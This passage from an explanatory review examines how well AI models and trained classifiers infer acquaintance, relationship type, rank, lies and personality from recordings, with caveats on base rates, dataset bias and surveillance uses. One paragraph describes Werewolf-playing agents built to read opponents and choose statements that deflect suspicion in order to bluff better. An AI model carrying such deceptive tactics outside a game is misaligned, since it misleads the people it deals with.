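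Despite these differences, people and models tended to find the same pairs hard. Girard and colleagues correlated the share of people who judged each pair correctly with the share of models that did, treating familiar pairs and strangers separately so that the models' lean would not distort the comparison. The correlations were 0.61 for text, 0.58 for sound and 0.44 for video. For the best model alone, they were 0.24, 0.26 and 0.47. Some clips evidently contain misleading behaviour or little useful behaviour. The shared difficulty weakens human review as a safeguard, because a person checking a model's answer on a difficult clip is more likely than usual to get it wrong too.

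### Models that declined to answer

Three audio models gave no usable answer for many of the 96 clips. OpenAI's gpt-audio answered 43, its smaller gpt-audio-mini answered 27, and Qwen2-Audio answered 68. Leaving the unanswered clips out of the scores made little difference to the comparison, because the best model in each version answered every clip.

When these three models did answer, they were guessing. The larger OpenAI model called 42 of its 43 pairs familiar, and Qwen2-Audio called every pair strangers. OpenAI's gpt-audio-1.5 refused none of the 96 clips and got 53.1% right. Bystanders therefore can't rely on a model to decline, because another version from the same company may answer the same question.

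### What happens when few pairs know each other

FriendBench was designed so that half its pairs know each other, but most groups that someone might want to search don't have that even split. Suppose a camera covers 1,000 pairs of people, 50 of which know each other, and judges perform exactly as they did in the video version of the test.

Gemini 3.5 Flash would find 41.7% of the 50 acquainted pairs, or about 21. It would also wrongly flag 8.3% of the 950 stranger pairs, or about 79. The human majority would find more acquainted pairs but would wrongly flag three times as many stranger pairs.

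| Judge (hypothetical group) | Pairs flagged as familiar | Of these, right | Of these, wrong | Acquainted pairs missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best video model | 100 | 21 | 79 | 29 |
| Human majority vote | 277 | 35 | 242 | 15 |

When the model answers "familiar" about a pair in this group, it has about a 21% chance of being right. In a group where half the pairs know each other, the same answer would be right about 83% of the time, though the clip and wording could be identical. Neither the models nor the people had information about how common acquaintances were, so even a high confidence rating could not have taken the group into account.

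The result is more useful for screening. About one in five flagged pairs are acquainted, compared with one in 20 pairs chosen at random. That could help if a second look is easy and harmless. Screening this way is a poor choice if being flagged has consequences, because it flags 79 pairs of strangers and misses 29 of the 50 acquainted pairs.

The model's lean toward answering "strangers" lowers its score on a balanced test but helps here, where most pairs are strangers. With the same d' but no lean, it would flag about 309 pairs as friends and be right about 36 of them, or 12%. Overall accuracy is a poor guide because answering "strangers" every time would be right for 950 of the 1,000 pairs, while the model would be right for about 892 and the human majority for about 743.

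These figures are rough because the false-alarm rate rests on only four misread pairs. Its 95% interval runs from about 3% to 20%, so roughly 10% to 40% of the flagged pairs would really know each other. For half of the flags to be right while the model still finds 41.7% of the acquainted pairs, it could mistake only about one stranger pair in 46 for acquaintances, but it mistook one in 12 in the test. Girard and colleagues caution against using these models for consequential judgments about real people.

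### How far the result reaches

All the clips show one kind of conversation, filmed in a studio with fixed cameras and lapel microphones. A few participants also had acting instructions, including one who had to become emotional and overwhelmed by the choice. People in a café, on a phone video or in a group of five may behave quite differently. The human scores come only from people in the United States, who may read Americans better or worse than people from other countries would.

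Because the test has a single label for all familiar pairs, its score cannot show whether a model is good at recognising couples but useless with colleagues. Girard and colleagues asked people what they had paid attention to when making their judgments, but the answers rarely predicted who was accurate.

The scores also date from July 2026. The researchers tested Gemini 3.5 when Google already offered a newer Flash model, Gemini 3.6. The scores are weak evidence about the limits of models released since. Later scores on the same clips will need careful interpretation, because the answers are public and may be in newer models' training data. A version with hidden answers is planned but was not available when the dataset was released.

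### Whole conversations and kinds of relationship

A longer recording should make the task easier, and the words can also help when people are free to talk about anything. Guan, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested both possibilities in *Who Are They to Each Other?*, giving models transcripts, sound, or both from 607 whole conversations in the Seamless Interaction dataset. The models included OpenAI's GPT-5 mini and GPT-5.4 for text and gpt-audio-1.5 for sound.

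The best result was 75.0%, from three copies of gpt-audio-1.5 that debated their answers using both the sound and the transcript. Always answering "familiar" would have scored 72.7%, because 441 of the 607 pairs knew each other. When asked directly, GPT-5 mini scored 67.7% from the transcripts. GPT-5.4 scored 65.7%, which fell to 62.2% at its highest reasoning setting. Guan and colleagues suggest that the task depends more on combining many faint hints than on long chains of deduction.

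They prefer macro F1, which averages a model's performance on familiar pairs and on strangers, so ignoring either group lowers the score. Always answering "familiar" would score about 42%, and the best system reached 66.5%. So the models did pick up some real signal, though it barely shows in the share of correct answers.

Guan and colleagues also had 27 people judge 50 of the conversations. With sound and transcript together, the people reached a macro F1 of 65.4% and the best system 66.8%. With sound alone, the people scored 62.8% and the best system 56.9%. In FriendBench, by contrast, the best model did at least as well as the majority on sound. But Guan and colleagues did not test any Gemini model, and gpt-audio-1.5 was near chance in FriendBench as well. Whether models appear better or worse than people can therefore depend on which models are tested.

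Identifying the kind of relationship between the familiar pairs was harder. Of the 441 pairs, 273 were friends, 102 were relatives, 51 were romantic partners and 15 were coworkers. Always answering "friends" would be right 61.9% of the time, and no system beat that. When asked directly, GPT-5 mini recognised two of the 102 family pairs from their transcripts, and no method recognised more than 24.5% of them. People were also poor at this. They named the right relationship for about 30% of the familiar pairs and agreed with each other only weakly.

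General-purpose models cannot reliably tell what relationship two people have from hearing several minutes of their conversation. This matters for privacy because the sensitive fact is usually the kind of relationship, such as being a couple, rather than whether the two have met before.

### Programs trained for the task

Systems built for this one task may do considerably better. *DyShip* (Sturges, Thebaud and colleagues, 2026) trained small classifiers on about 580 hours of audio from Seamless Interaction, without transcripts. The researchers cut the speech into five-second pieces and converted each piece into various numerical descriptions, including a spectrogram, which maps how a sound's energy is spread across pitch and time. Each classifier estimated from each piece how likely the speakers were to know each other, and the researchers averaged these estimates over the conversation.

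The best single classifier, which used spectrograms, was right for 87.8% of 607 test conversations. The matching count suggests that these are the conversations Guan and colleagues used, in which case the baseline is 72.7%. Several classifiers also reached about 0.9 on a measure that ignores response bias, the probability that a classifier gives a higher score to a randomly chosen familiar pair than to a randomly chosen pair of strangers. On this measure, the d' of 1.12 for the best video model in FriendBench corresponds to about 0.79.

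There is good reason for caution about the 87.8%. The 607 conversations involve only 55 pairs, about 11 conversations each, so the effective sample is much smaller than 607. Sturges and colleagues made sure that no person appeared in both training and test, which rules out recognising a voice, but they report no control for the recording site. In *friend bench*, whose clips come from three sites of the same dataset, many of the original recordings from one site are roughly 20 decibels louder than those from another. A classifier working on sound could learn to recognise a site, which would help it if some sites had filmed more strangers than others. Girard and colleagues balanced the sites to prevent this.

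The classifiers also processed each stretch of speech separately, so they could not use pauses between turns or the way two speakers adapt to each other. If the result is genuine, people simply sound different when they talk to someone they know. That would fit Bryant and colleagues' finding that listeners judged friendship from how freely each person laughed. The result may instead come from the recording conditions, in which case it will disappear on other recordings. Sturges and colleagues plan to test their method on telephone calls, which should help show which explanation is right.

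They also trained five classifiers to tell relatives from other pairs, and the best single one was right 85.2% of the time. That is only about two percentage points better than always answering "not related", since just 102 of the 607 conversations were between family members. One classifier scored 83.4% by giving that answer almost every time, yet its underlying scores ranked a related pair above an unrelated one 91% of the time, so it had learned something about kinship but its threshold was badly placed. An unweighted average of all five classifiers' estimates was right 89.0% of the time.

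Tang, Dogan and colleagues (2026), in *Hierarchical Multimodal Interaction Reasoning for Dyadic Relationship Recognition*, offer a useful check, because they trained one design of network on three different datasets. It uses the face, body, voice and words of both people and compares them with each other. The score is the share of each class that the network identified, averaged over the classes:

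- On UDIVA, which labels pairs as known or unknown to each other, the network scored 62.5%, where guessing would earn 50%.
- On NoXi, with four levels from strangers to very good friends, it scored 58.5%, where guessing would earn 25%.
- On Seamless Interaction, with five kinds of relationship, it scored 63.0%, where guessing would earn 20%. It identified 75% of the couples but only 52% of the strangers.

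On the proportion index, these scores become 0.63, 0.81 and 0.87, so the same method did far better on Seamless Interaction than on UDIVA, even though the UDIVA question is simpler. Tang and colleagues point out that UDIVA shows people seated and only from the waist up, which hides many bodily cues. The way they split the data may also have helped. They never put clips from the same conversation in both training and test, but the same two people could still appear in both through different conversations.

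Trained classifiers may thus already extract more from a recording than general models do, at least when the recording resembles their training data. The UDIVA result is a reason not to assume the same for other recordings. Classifiers also need labelled data, but the Seamless Interaction recordings are public, and Sturges and colleagues trained each of their networks on a single, rather old graphics card.

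### Who outranks whom

Rank at work is usually recorded, so guesses about it should be easy to check. In *Identifying Power Relations in Conversations using Multi-Agent Social Reasoning*, Wu, Goldwasser and colleagues (2025) selected six-turn exchanges between one professor and one student from transcripts of real research meetings. They asked which speaker had more power, and the correct answer was always the professor.

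Six PhD students, who presumably knew this kind of meeting well, were right 46.3% of the time. GPT-3.5 was right 49.0% of the time when asked directly, and 54.3% with a method that had copies of the model argue for each speaker and then weighed the arguments for consistency. A classifier trained on other snippets from the same meetings got 55.0%. With only 151 test snippets, coin tosses would usually score between 42% and 58%, so none of these results is distinguishable from guessing.

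GPT-3.5 was already an old model by then, so its score is mainly of historical interest. The human score is more informative because it suggests that six turns of informal technical talk contain little readable evidence of rank. The transcripts omitted tone of voice, seating and who interrupted whom. Viewers in Schmid Mast and Hall's study, by contrast, could judge status from photographs, which showed clothes and posture.

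Written messages in a formal hierarchy reveal more. When the energy company Enron collapsed, its internal emails became public, and researchers matched them with its organisational charts. *Dialog Structure Through the Lens of Gender, Gender Environment, and Power* (2017) uses the resulting dataset, which covers 1,518 employees. It contains 2,155 pairs of a boss and a direct subordinate, or 13,724 pairs including more distant superiors. As early as 2011, a program trained on the wording of the emails identified relative status correctly about 78% of the time. An email to a superior often requests approval or reports on work done, which nearly states the relationship.

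No comparable test seems to exist in which a multimodal model watches or listens to two people and is scored against their recorded positions. In recent work on models and social power, *The Shape of Power* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) instead uses film scenes and scores models against the labels of native speakers. We therefore still don't know how well a model could pick out the boss in a recorded meeting, although employers could easily check its answers against their own staff lists.

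## Intentions and lies: tests where only the person knows the truth

A staff list shows who the boss is, but no comparable record shows what a person intends. People can hide their intentions, change them an hour later, or not yet have formed them when they are filmed. Researchers therefore create situations in which they know the truth, either by telling people to lie in an experiment or by using a game whose rules give each player a secret.

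A high score on predicting someone's next movement would be poor evidence that a model can infer concealed plans. When someone reaches for a cup, the movement shows the goal, and a researcher can stop the video early and check the model's prediction against the rest. But someone planning to quit a job may show no sign of it, may try to look committed, and may change their mind before anyone can check. The tests in this section cover concealment, but only of secret roles in a game and of facts or feelings that people lie about. None of them requires a model to predict a decision like a resignation.

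### Lies in a game of Werewolf

In the party game One Night Ultimate Werewolf, players receive secret roles, some act in secret during a "night" phase, and then everyone argues and votes on whom to eliminate. Kang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Can MLLMs Read the Room?*, used recorded games to build MIDA, a test of 2,360 statements. Of these, 819 come from 40 games between novices and the rest from YouTube videos of more experienced players.

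The researchers noted by hand what each player did at night, such as whom the Robber targeted. They then gave Gemini 2.5 Pro the rules, roles, night actions and votes, and had it label each statement true if it followed from what the speaker knew at that moment, false if it contradicted that knowledge, and neutral otherwise. A player who was honestly mistaken therefore didn't count as lying. People checked a fifth of the labels from the novice games and agreed with 96.6% of them.

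This answer key is unusually reliable for research on lying, but narrow. A werewolf who knows that Paul is innocent and says "I think Paul is suspicious" is bluffing, but her statement is labeled neutral because it is only an opinion.

Kang and colleagues gave 12 models the rules, the conversation so far and the statement, and asked each to choose one of the three labels. The table shows results for the novice games. F1 for lies combines the share of lies a model caught with the share of its accusations that were right, and macro F1 is again the average F1 over all the labels.

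| Judge | All statements right | True or false claims right | F1 for lies | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always "neutral" | 84.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 30.5% |
| Random guessing | 33.5% | 33.1% | – | 23.7% |
| GPT-4o | 74.0% | 27.6% | 29.9% | 51.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 66.3% | 39.4% | 9.1% | 44.5% |
| GPT-5 mini | 69.7% | 10.2% | 4.1% | 36.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 68.6% | 26.0% | 19.2% | 44.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 71.7% | 4.7% | 5.9% | 35.2% |
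| Qwen2.5-VL (7B) | 76.4% | 33.9% | 0.0% | 48.8% |
| Llama 3 (8B) | 51.2% | 68.5% | 0.0% | 34.2% |

Most talk in the game consists of questions, guesses and opinions, so always answering "neutral" would be right 84.5% of the time. No model was that accurate, but most scored higher than this baseline on macro F1, which shows that they could pick out some of the factual claims.

The harder task was judging the 127 statements in the novice games that were either true or false. GPT-4o got 35 right and GPT-5 mini 13, fewer than the 42 or so expected from random guessing, mainly because they answered "neutral" too often. Llama 3 seems to have done best, with 87, but it identified no lies. At least 87 of the statements were therefore true, so calling every statement true would have scored at least as well. That leaves at most 40 lies, too few to measure lie detection precisely. More than half of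 experienced players' claims about their own role were false, compared with 19% of novices' claims. GPT-4o had the best F1 score for detecting lies in the experienced players' games, at 41.6%.

Kang and colleagues blame three weaknesses: excessive caution, a failure to track what each player knows, and poor use of faces and voices. There is good evidence that context matters, since GPT-4o mini's correct answers on the 127 claims fell from 50 to 17 without the earlier conversation. Giving it a running record of each player's beliefs raised the number from 50 to 53, too small a gain to prove much. Gemini 2.5 Pro, which wrote the labels, could label the games well when it knew everyone's role, but got only 26% of the claims right when it had to work from the conversation.

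The evidence on faces and voices is weaker than the benchmark's multimodal design suggests. The main scores for GPT-4o mini and Qwen2.5-VL are identical to their text-only scores, so both were apparently given only a transcript. With one video frame added, GPT-4o mini's macro F1 rose by 2.5 points, but it got one fewer claim right. Given face, body and voice together, it got only 19 claims right.

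The study compares the models with guessing and older programs, not human players, so it does not show whether people would do better. The newest models tested date from 2025. Kang and colleagues warn against using models trained on this data in interrogation or hiring, because the labels depend on the rules of a closed game.

MIDA also tests whether models can recognise what a player is trying to do with a statement, such as accusing someone, defending themselves or calling for a vote. On the novice games, GPT-4o had the best average F1 of the 12 models, at 59.0%. Older language models trained for this task reached 61.0%. Defence was the hardest tactic to recognise, and no model scored above 37% on it in those games.

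Other researchers have built models that play Werewolf. The agent in *MultiMind* (Zhang, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) uses players' faces, voices and words, estimates how much each player suspects the others, and searches for the statement that will draw the least suspicion to itself. The agent in *CaM-Wolf* (Zhang, Ye and colleagues, 2026) was trained to connect other players' behaviour on video with their hidden roles, and it plays as an animated avatar. Both agents infer intentions in order to bluff better. Winning at Werewolf also takes argument and luck, so an agent's success would not show how accurately it reads faces.

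### Models that suspect almost everyone, or almost no one

Outside games, the simplest test is to show a model a recording and ask whether the person is lying. Markowitz and Levine (2025), in *The (in)efficacy of AI personas in deception detection experiments*, ran 12 such studies with Gemini 1.5 Flash, a small, now old Google model. They varied the length and type of recording, the share of liars and the model's persona. The model did best on people talking about their feelings towards friends, judging 57.7% correctly.

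*Can AI tell when someone's lying?* (Higley, 2025), an article from Markowitz's university, reports that in one of the studies the model recognised 85.8% of the lies but only 19.5% of the truthful statements. Treating lies as the target, the hit rate is 0.858 and the false-alarm rate is 0.805, which gives a sensitivity (d') of about 0.21 and a bias (c) of about −0.97. The d' is close to the 0.2 implied by the 54% that people score in lie-detection studies, so the model was about as good as people usually are at telling lies from truths. It differed from them in its extreme bias towards answering "lying". Among 100 people of whom five were lying, it would catch about four liars and accuse about 76 honest people.

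The lean varied with the kind of interview. The preprint of the same studies reports that the model judged more than three-quarters of people interrogated about cheating to be liars, but leaned strongly towards "truthful" for people talking about friends. On a set of interviews that people judge correctly over 70% of the time, the model did worse than guessing. Its accuracy fell to 15.9% when the share of liars was realistic, because it suspected nearly everyone and most people were honest.

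Other models have erred in the opposite direction, by believing too many statements. Markowitz and Hancock (2023), in *Generative AI Are More Truth-Biased Than Humans*, had people and language models judge whether statements were true. The models believed between 67% and 99% of them, depending on the model and prompt, while people believed 59% to 64%. Unless someone has measured a model's bias in the exact setting where it will be used, its judgment that a person is lying or telling the truth may reflect little more than that bias.

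People may still act on the answer. In *Lie detection algorithms disrupt the social dynamics of accusation behavior* (von Schenk, Klockmann and colleagues, 2024), participants judging written statements were reluctant to accuse anyone of lying when they had no help. They made more accusations when a lie-detection program was available. Only 31% asked for its advice, but most of those who did followed it. The program was more accurate than people, so some of the extra accusations may have been justified, though most would not be with a model like the one in the interrogation study.

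### What trained detectors learn

Programs trained specifically to detect lies have much higher reported scores. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (Loconte, Festor and colleagues, 2026) combined results from 3,653 programs that judge written or transcribed statements. Their average accuracy was 74.4%, adjusted to a test with equal numbers of true and false statements.

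That figure is weaker evidence about recorded conversations than it seems. Of the research reports, 42% studied fake reviews, and only 12% used statements whose truth the researchers could fully verify. For experiments conducted in person, the estimated accuracy was 62%, with a 95% interval from 45% to 76%, which includes the accuracy expected from guessing. Large language models did no better than older statistical methods, with estimated accuracies of 78.7% and 79.9% after adjusting for other differences. Loconte and colleagues suspect that accuracy has a ceiling of 70% to 75%, because methods in which people code statements by hand reach about the same range.

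Programs that also use faces and voices have far less data to learn from. *SVC 2026* (Zhu, Niu and colleagues, 2026) describes the five most common datasets.

| Dataset | Setting | People | Clips | Share lies | What fixes the truth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-life Trials | Courtroom | 56 | 121 | 50% | Outcome of the trial |
| Bag of Lies | Laboratory | 35 | 325 | 50% | Speaker's choice to lie about a picture |
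| MU3D | Laboratory | 80 | 320 | 50% | Speaker's own word on whom they like |
| Box of Lies | Game show | 26 | 1,049 | 82% | The game |
| DOLOS | Game show | 213 | 1,675 | 54% | The game |

The courtroom set contains the only high-stakes lies, but it has the least reliable labels. A clip counts as a lie if the trial ended in a guilty verdict, but juries make mistakes, and a guilty defendant can say true things. The set also mixes trial footage with statements from crime programmes and testimony from the Innocence Project, which works to free wrongly convicted people. A program could therefore learn to recognise the type of footage instead of the lie.

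Mambreyan, Punskaya and Gunes (2022), in *Dataset Bias in Deception Detection*, demonstrated a similar shortcut with the courtroom clips, on which some earlier programs had reached 99%. They trained a program only to recognise the speaker's sex, then had it answer "lie" for every woman and "truth" for every man. It got 64.6% right, compared with 57.4% for a program trained on lies in the usual way with the same video features. The usual program did better on the measure that ignores response bias (69.3% against 59.3%), so it had probably learned something besides sex, though not necessarily anything about lying. When they applied leading methods to a dataset without the sex bias, the results were no better than chance.

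MU3D is designed to prevent this shortcut. Each of its 80 people describes someone they like and someone they dislike, once truthfully and once falsely, so recognising the speaker or the speaker's sex doesn't help to detect a lie. *Hidden in Plain Sight* (Miah, Anika and colleagues, 2025) compared the same methods on both datasets. Given transcripts and some solved examples, GPT-4o classified 79.6% of the courtroom clips correctly but only 55.7% of the MU3D clips. A network trained on video alone scored 82.1% on the courtroom clips and 54.1% on MU3D.

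Miah and colleagues suggest that people give themselves away in unrehearsed courtroom testimony but can mask signs of lying in a laboratory. The model's use of shortcuts would explain the gap equally well. GPT-4o may have recognised some cases, since the clips include famous ones such as the trial of Jodi Arias.

Miah and colleagues tested two general models, LLaVA-NeXT-Video and Qwen2-VL, on video without transcripts. Neither did better than guessing on either set, with scores between 50.0% and 52.1%. The models' low frame rates are one likely cause. LLaVA-NeXT-Video described a woman's hand gestures as minimal in a clip where human annotators had recorded complex hand movements.

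The models' written explanations also show how ordinary speech can look suspicious. People are often vague when they talk about friends. Llama 3.1 cited vagueness as a reason in 16 of the MU3D clips and called all 16 speakers liars, but 11 were telling the truth.

### Scores on unfamiliar recordings

A shortcut that works on one dataset usually fails on another, so the most informative test is to train a model on some datasets and test it on a different one. *DecepGPT* (2026) reports 87.8% accuracy on the courtroom clips for a multimodal model trained to detect lies. When the model was trained on two of three other datasets and tested on the third, its accuracy was 63.5%, 59.6% or 57.2%, depending on which dataset was held out, and 60.1% on average. Without two components designed to make the model more robust, the average was 51.9%. These tests did not include the courtroom clips, so some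 of the drop from 87.8% may be due to harder material rather than a failure to transfer.

Public contests, whose organisers check the submissions, support the same conclusion. *SVC 2025* (Lin, Ma and colleagues, 2025) describes the first, in which 21 teams submitted results and the best reached 62.4%. In the 2026 contest, the best of 18 teams reached 71.4%. That team used software to measure facial movements and emotions, turned the measurements into written descriptions, and had a language model analyse the descriptions.

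The runner-up in 2026 scored 57.6%, but its F1 was only 7.7%. Both figures are possible only if the program gave the same answer for nearly every clip and that answer was right for at least 56% of the clips. The same explanation applies to the third-placed team, which scored 57.2% with an F1 of 11.3%. So only one of the 18 teams clearly beat a program that always gives the same answer.

The drop is smaller for text. Loconte and colleagues estimate 76.4% for programs tested on a different dataset and 81.1% for those tested on held-out parts of the same one. Patterns in wording may carry over better than patterns in faces, although in much of the text research, programs are trained on one collection of online writing and tested on another. Only about a quarter of the programs were tested on a different dataset.

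*Artificial Intelligence can Recognize Whether a Job Applicant is Selling and/or Lying* (2026) makes a contrary claim about job interviews. It reports that AI used applicants' facial expressions and head movements to judge whether they were selling themselves or lying, and that it was much more accurate than human interviewers. Interviewers may be poor at this, and the result would have to hold for new applicants in interviews recorded elsewhere before an employer could rely on it.

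## Agreement with human viewers on relationships, status and personality

Most recordings come with no record of who had met before or who was lying, so researchers often judge models against viewers' opinions. Viewers rate how friendly, dominant or close the people in a clip seem, and a model scores well when its ratings match theirs.

Comparing a model's answers with those of human viewers works on film scenes and strangers' YouTube videos, where researchers cannot question the people on screen. It also covers qualities such as warmth, which official records don't include. But it measures agreement with viewers' impressions, which can be wrong. If most viewers take the older man at a table for the boss, when the boss is actually the young woman beside him, a model is marked correct for making the same mistake. Viewers also disagree with each other, which limits how high any model can score.

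### Six scales for a relationship

*PIVOTS-Bench* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2026) applies this design to relationships. It scores each relationship on six scales from −2 to +2 rather than using labels such as "parent and child", because one parent and child may be affectionate and another pair hostile. Each pair gets two scores per scale, one for each person's view of the relationship.

On the power scale, +2 means the person holds all the control, as a judge does when sentencing a defendant. A manager dealing with an employee would get +1, and equals would get 0. The less powerful person gets the matching negative score, so a graduate student talking to a professor should get −1 and the professor +1.

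The videos were 121 half-minute clips from Social-IQ 2.0, an existing collection of videos with questions about social situations, and 70 YouTube videos, most of them interviews. The models received eight frames from each video, a transcript and the definitions of the scales. Only an exact match with the key counted, so guessing at random among the five options would score 20%. GPT-5 matched the key 56.9% of the time on the Social-IQ clips and 58.9% on the YouTube videos. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 47.7% and 54.7%, and three open Qwen3-VL models from Alibaba scored between 24% and 41%.

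Comparing these results with 20% makes them look better than they are, because some scores are much more common than others. Of the 765 power labels, 544 are 0, so a program that always answered "equal" would be right 71% of the time. The table compares the two best models with this kind of fixed answer, weighting each video set by its number of questions.

| Scale | Runs between | Always the most common label | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
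|---|---|---|---|---|
| Power | Equal and unequal | 71% | 67% | 63% |
| Involvement | Superficial and intense | 45% | 58% | 52% |
| Valence | Unpleasant and pleasant | 55% | 54% | 33% |
| Objective | Task-oriented and personal | 42% | 47% | 54% |
| Permanence | One-off and lifelong | 31% | 57% | 49% |
| Stance | Competitive and cooperative | 56% | 61% | 45% |
| Average | | 50% | 57% | 49% |

A model that doesn't know which labels are common cannot exploit them this way, so it may have some skill even if it scores below the fixed answer. GPT-5 evidently picked up a good deal about how lasting and deep a relationship was. But on power, neither model beat a program that ignores the video.

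The lopsided labels probably also explain why a small model scores so well on power. The smallest Qwen3-VL model, with 4 billion parameters, scored 72.0% on power in the YouTube videos, close to GPT-5's 73.7%, but only 16.8% on involvement, where GPT-5 scored 50.4%. When the 32-billion-parameter version had to score both people on all six scales at once, it reached 87.0% on power in the same videos. These models are much more likely to be defaulting to "equal" than judging rank better than GPT-5. A separate score for the 221 unequal labels would show whether any of them can tell who has more power.

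### Labels that began as a model's answers

GPT-5 also drafted every score in the answer key. Zhang and colleagues checked the drafts and changed 25.3% of them, so about three-quarters of the key consists of scores from GPT-5 that they accepted unchanged.

This gives GPT-5 an advantage over the other models, though a smaller one than it might be, because GPT-5 had more information when drafting than in the test. For the Social-IQ clips, it could use the collection's questions and answers, which describe what is going on, when drafting, but it had only the frames and the transcript in the test. This may be why it matched its own partly corrected drafts only 57% of the time.

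The researchers tried to check whether GPT-5's draft labels had swayed them. On 35 videos, they compared labels made entirely by people with labels made by correcting the drafts. Agreement was 0.84, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. They point out that people who lean towards a suggested number could produce the same agreement. The annotators were all members of the research team, and none was a native speaker of English, the language of the videos.

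Comparisons that change only what a model receives are more useful, because flaws in the answer key affect both scores. When Zhang and colleagues replaced words such as "father" and "Your Honor" in the transcripts with neutral placeholders, the larger Qwen3-VL model lost 2.5 points on the Social-IQ clips and 4.2 on the YouTube videos. Words that practically state the relationship therefore account for only a small part of its score. Adding video frames to the full transcripts raised its score by about three points on both sets. Sound may matter more, since a different model, Qwen3-Omni, lost 8.3 points on the Social-IQ clips without it, though only 1.8 on the YouTube videos, where people behave with more restraint.

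Instructing the larger Qwen3-VL model to rate in stages and cite evidence raised its average by 6.7 points on the Social-IQ clips, which show lively everyday scenes, but lowered it by 9.3 points on the YouTube videos, which show serious conversations. Someone using such a model on new recordings would not know in advance whether the prompt would help or hurt.

Zhang and colleagues also summarise earlier tests, including SIV-Bench, which has 8,728 questions about 2,792 videos from TikTok and YouTube. Models did fairly well at understanding the scene but worse at inferring people's states and relationships.

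### A correlation of 0.79 with human ratings

A research group in Turku, Finland, obtained much more favourable results. In *GPT-4V shows human-like social perceptual capabilities at phenomenological and neural levels*, Santavirta, Wu and colleagues (2025) used 234 short clips, mainly from Hollywood films, and 468 stills from those clips. They had 2,254 people rate how strongly each of 138 social features was present, ranging from crying and touching someone to being submissive or morally righteous. Ten people rated each feature in each clip or still. Two features never appeared, which left 136.

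Although the paper's title mentions GPT-4V, the main results come from GPT-4.1, a later OpenAI model that the researchers tested in May 2025. The model received eight frames and a transcript for each clip and rated all the features at once. The researchers averaged five rounds of its ratings. Across all features, these averages correlated 0.79 with the average human ratings, for both clips and stills.

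The 0.79 correlation partly reflects knowledge of which features are common. Any judge who knows that talking is more frequent in films than nudity will get some correlation without looking at the clip, which is another case of Kenny's stereotype accuracy. Comparing different clips on the same feature removes this advantage, and the average correlation was then 0.74.

Santavirta and colleagues compared the model's correlation of 0.74 to the correlations among human raters. One person's ratings correlated 0.59 with the average of the other raters for stills and 0.66 for clips, so the model predicted the average rating better than a typical person did. The average of five people correlated 0.75 with the average of five others for stills and 0.81 for clips, so the model was about level with a group of five on stills and behind it on clips.

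That comparison slightly favours the model, because the model's target was the average of ten people, which is steadier than an average of five. The standard formula for the reliability of averages suggests that the average of five people would correlate with the average of ten others at about 0.80 for stills and 0.85 for clips. The model still compares well with a single rater, but it does not replace a small panel.

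On clips, the model's correlation was 0.93 for crying but only 0.27 for ignoring someone. It also did considerably worse than a single person on whispering, yelling and wanting something. The errors on whispering and yelling are unsurprising because a transcript does not capture loudness. Of these features, wanting something is the closest to an intention. Whether one person is ignoring another depends on what the first person doesn't do, which eight still frames may not show.

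The model also declined to rate 17 stills and 6 clips even after repeated attempts, and 18 of these 23 contained sex. Collecting its ratings cost about $100, while the human raters were paid more than $10,000. The low cost makes such models attractive for research, and also means that anyone with a large video archive could afford to have every scene rated.

The ratings describe performances. Actors and directors try to make a relationship clear to an audience, and there is no fact about that relationship beyond the script. A model's agreement with viewers about whether two characters seem loyal is therefore poor evidence that it could tell whether two real colleagues are loyal.

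### Why 350 other models did badly

*Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans* (Garcia, McMahon and colleagues, 2025), a study from Johns Hopkins University, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. The researchers tested more than 350 image, video and language models on three-second clips of two people. Viewers had rated the clips from 1 to 5 on questions such as whether the two were facing each other and whether the interaction seemed pleasant. The viewers tended to agree with one another, but the models predicted their ratings poorly.

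Several differences between the studies explain the contrast:

- **Material.** The Turku clips are film scenes lasting about ten seconds, often with dialogue, which the model received as a transcript. The Johns Hopkins clips are everyday scenes without sound.
- **Models.** GPT-4.1 can follow written instructions and draw on what it has learned from text about human behaviour. Most of the Johns Hopkins models only process images or video. According to Popular Science's *AI still can’t beat humans at reading social cues*, the researchers mainly used open models, some of them several years old, and did not include the latest ones from OpenAI or Anthropic.
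- **Measure.** Santavirta and colleagues asked for a rating. Garcia and colleagues instead took the internal numbers with which a model represents a clip and tested how well these predicted the viewers' ratings. A model can do badly on this measure because it was trained to recognise objects and has never had a reason to represent who is facing whom.

The language models did better than the image and video models, but their task was easier because they analysed captions written by people. Someone who describes two men as boxing for fun has already made the social judgment. The Johns Hopkins result is therefore strong evidence about vision models trained to recognise objects and actions, but weak evidence about multimodal models that can answer questions.

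*Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding* (2025) tested 351 vision models on 250 silent three-second clips of two people. Most could match viewers' ratings of how large the scene was but did worse on the distance between the two people and on whether they were facing each other, communicating or acting together. A list of the 3D positions of the people's joints predicted the viewers' ratings better than most of the models did. Much of what viewers notice in such clips is apparently where bodies are and which way they face, which standard vision models represent poorly.

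*Aligning Video Models with Human Social Judgments via Behavior-Guided Fine-Tuning* reports that, after further training on people's judgments, a video model explained some of the variation in those judgments that caption-based language models missed. *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (2025) extended the approach to a newer video model, V-JEPA 2.1, using judgments about which of three videos was the odd one out. It gives examples in which the model still disagreed with people after training.

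Such training makes a model's impressions more like viewers' impressions, whether or not the viewers are right. That is useful to a laboratory studying human perception, but an employer or the police would only get a crowd's conclusions faster.

### Apparent personality: the right rating for the wrong reason

Viewers form impressions of personality as readily as of relationships. Researchers use the term "apparent personality" for the personality that viewers attribute to someone, as opposed to what the person or close acquaintances report. They usually describe it with the Big Five traits: extraversion, agreeableness, conscientiousness, neuroticism (a tendency to worry and feel negative emotions) and openness to new experience.

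The main collection of such ratings is ChaLearn First Impressions, which contains about 10,000 clips, each showing one person talking for 15 seconds, with personality scores from online workers. *Perception or Prejudice* (Kang, Yan and colleagues, 2026) uses 1,104 of these clips to build a test called MM-OCEAN. Kang also led the study of lying in Werewolf, and MM-OCEAN addresses a similar worry, that a model can reach an answer without noticing anything relevant.

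Each model had three tasks per clip:

- It rated the person on each trait, on five levels from "very low" to "very high".
- It explained the ratings, and another model, GPT-4o mini, graded the explanation out of ten against reference notes.
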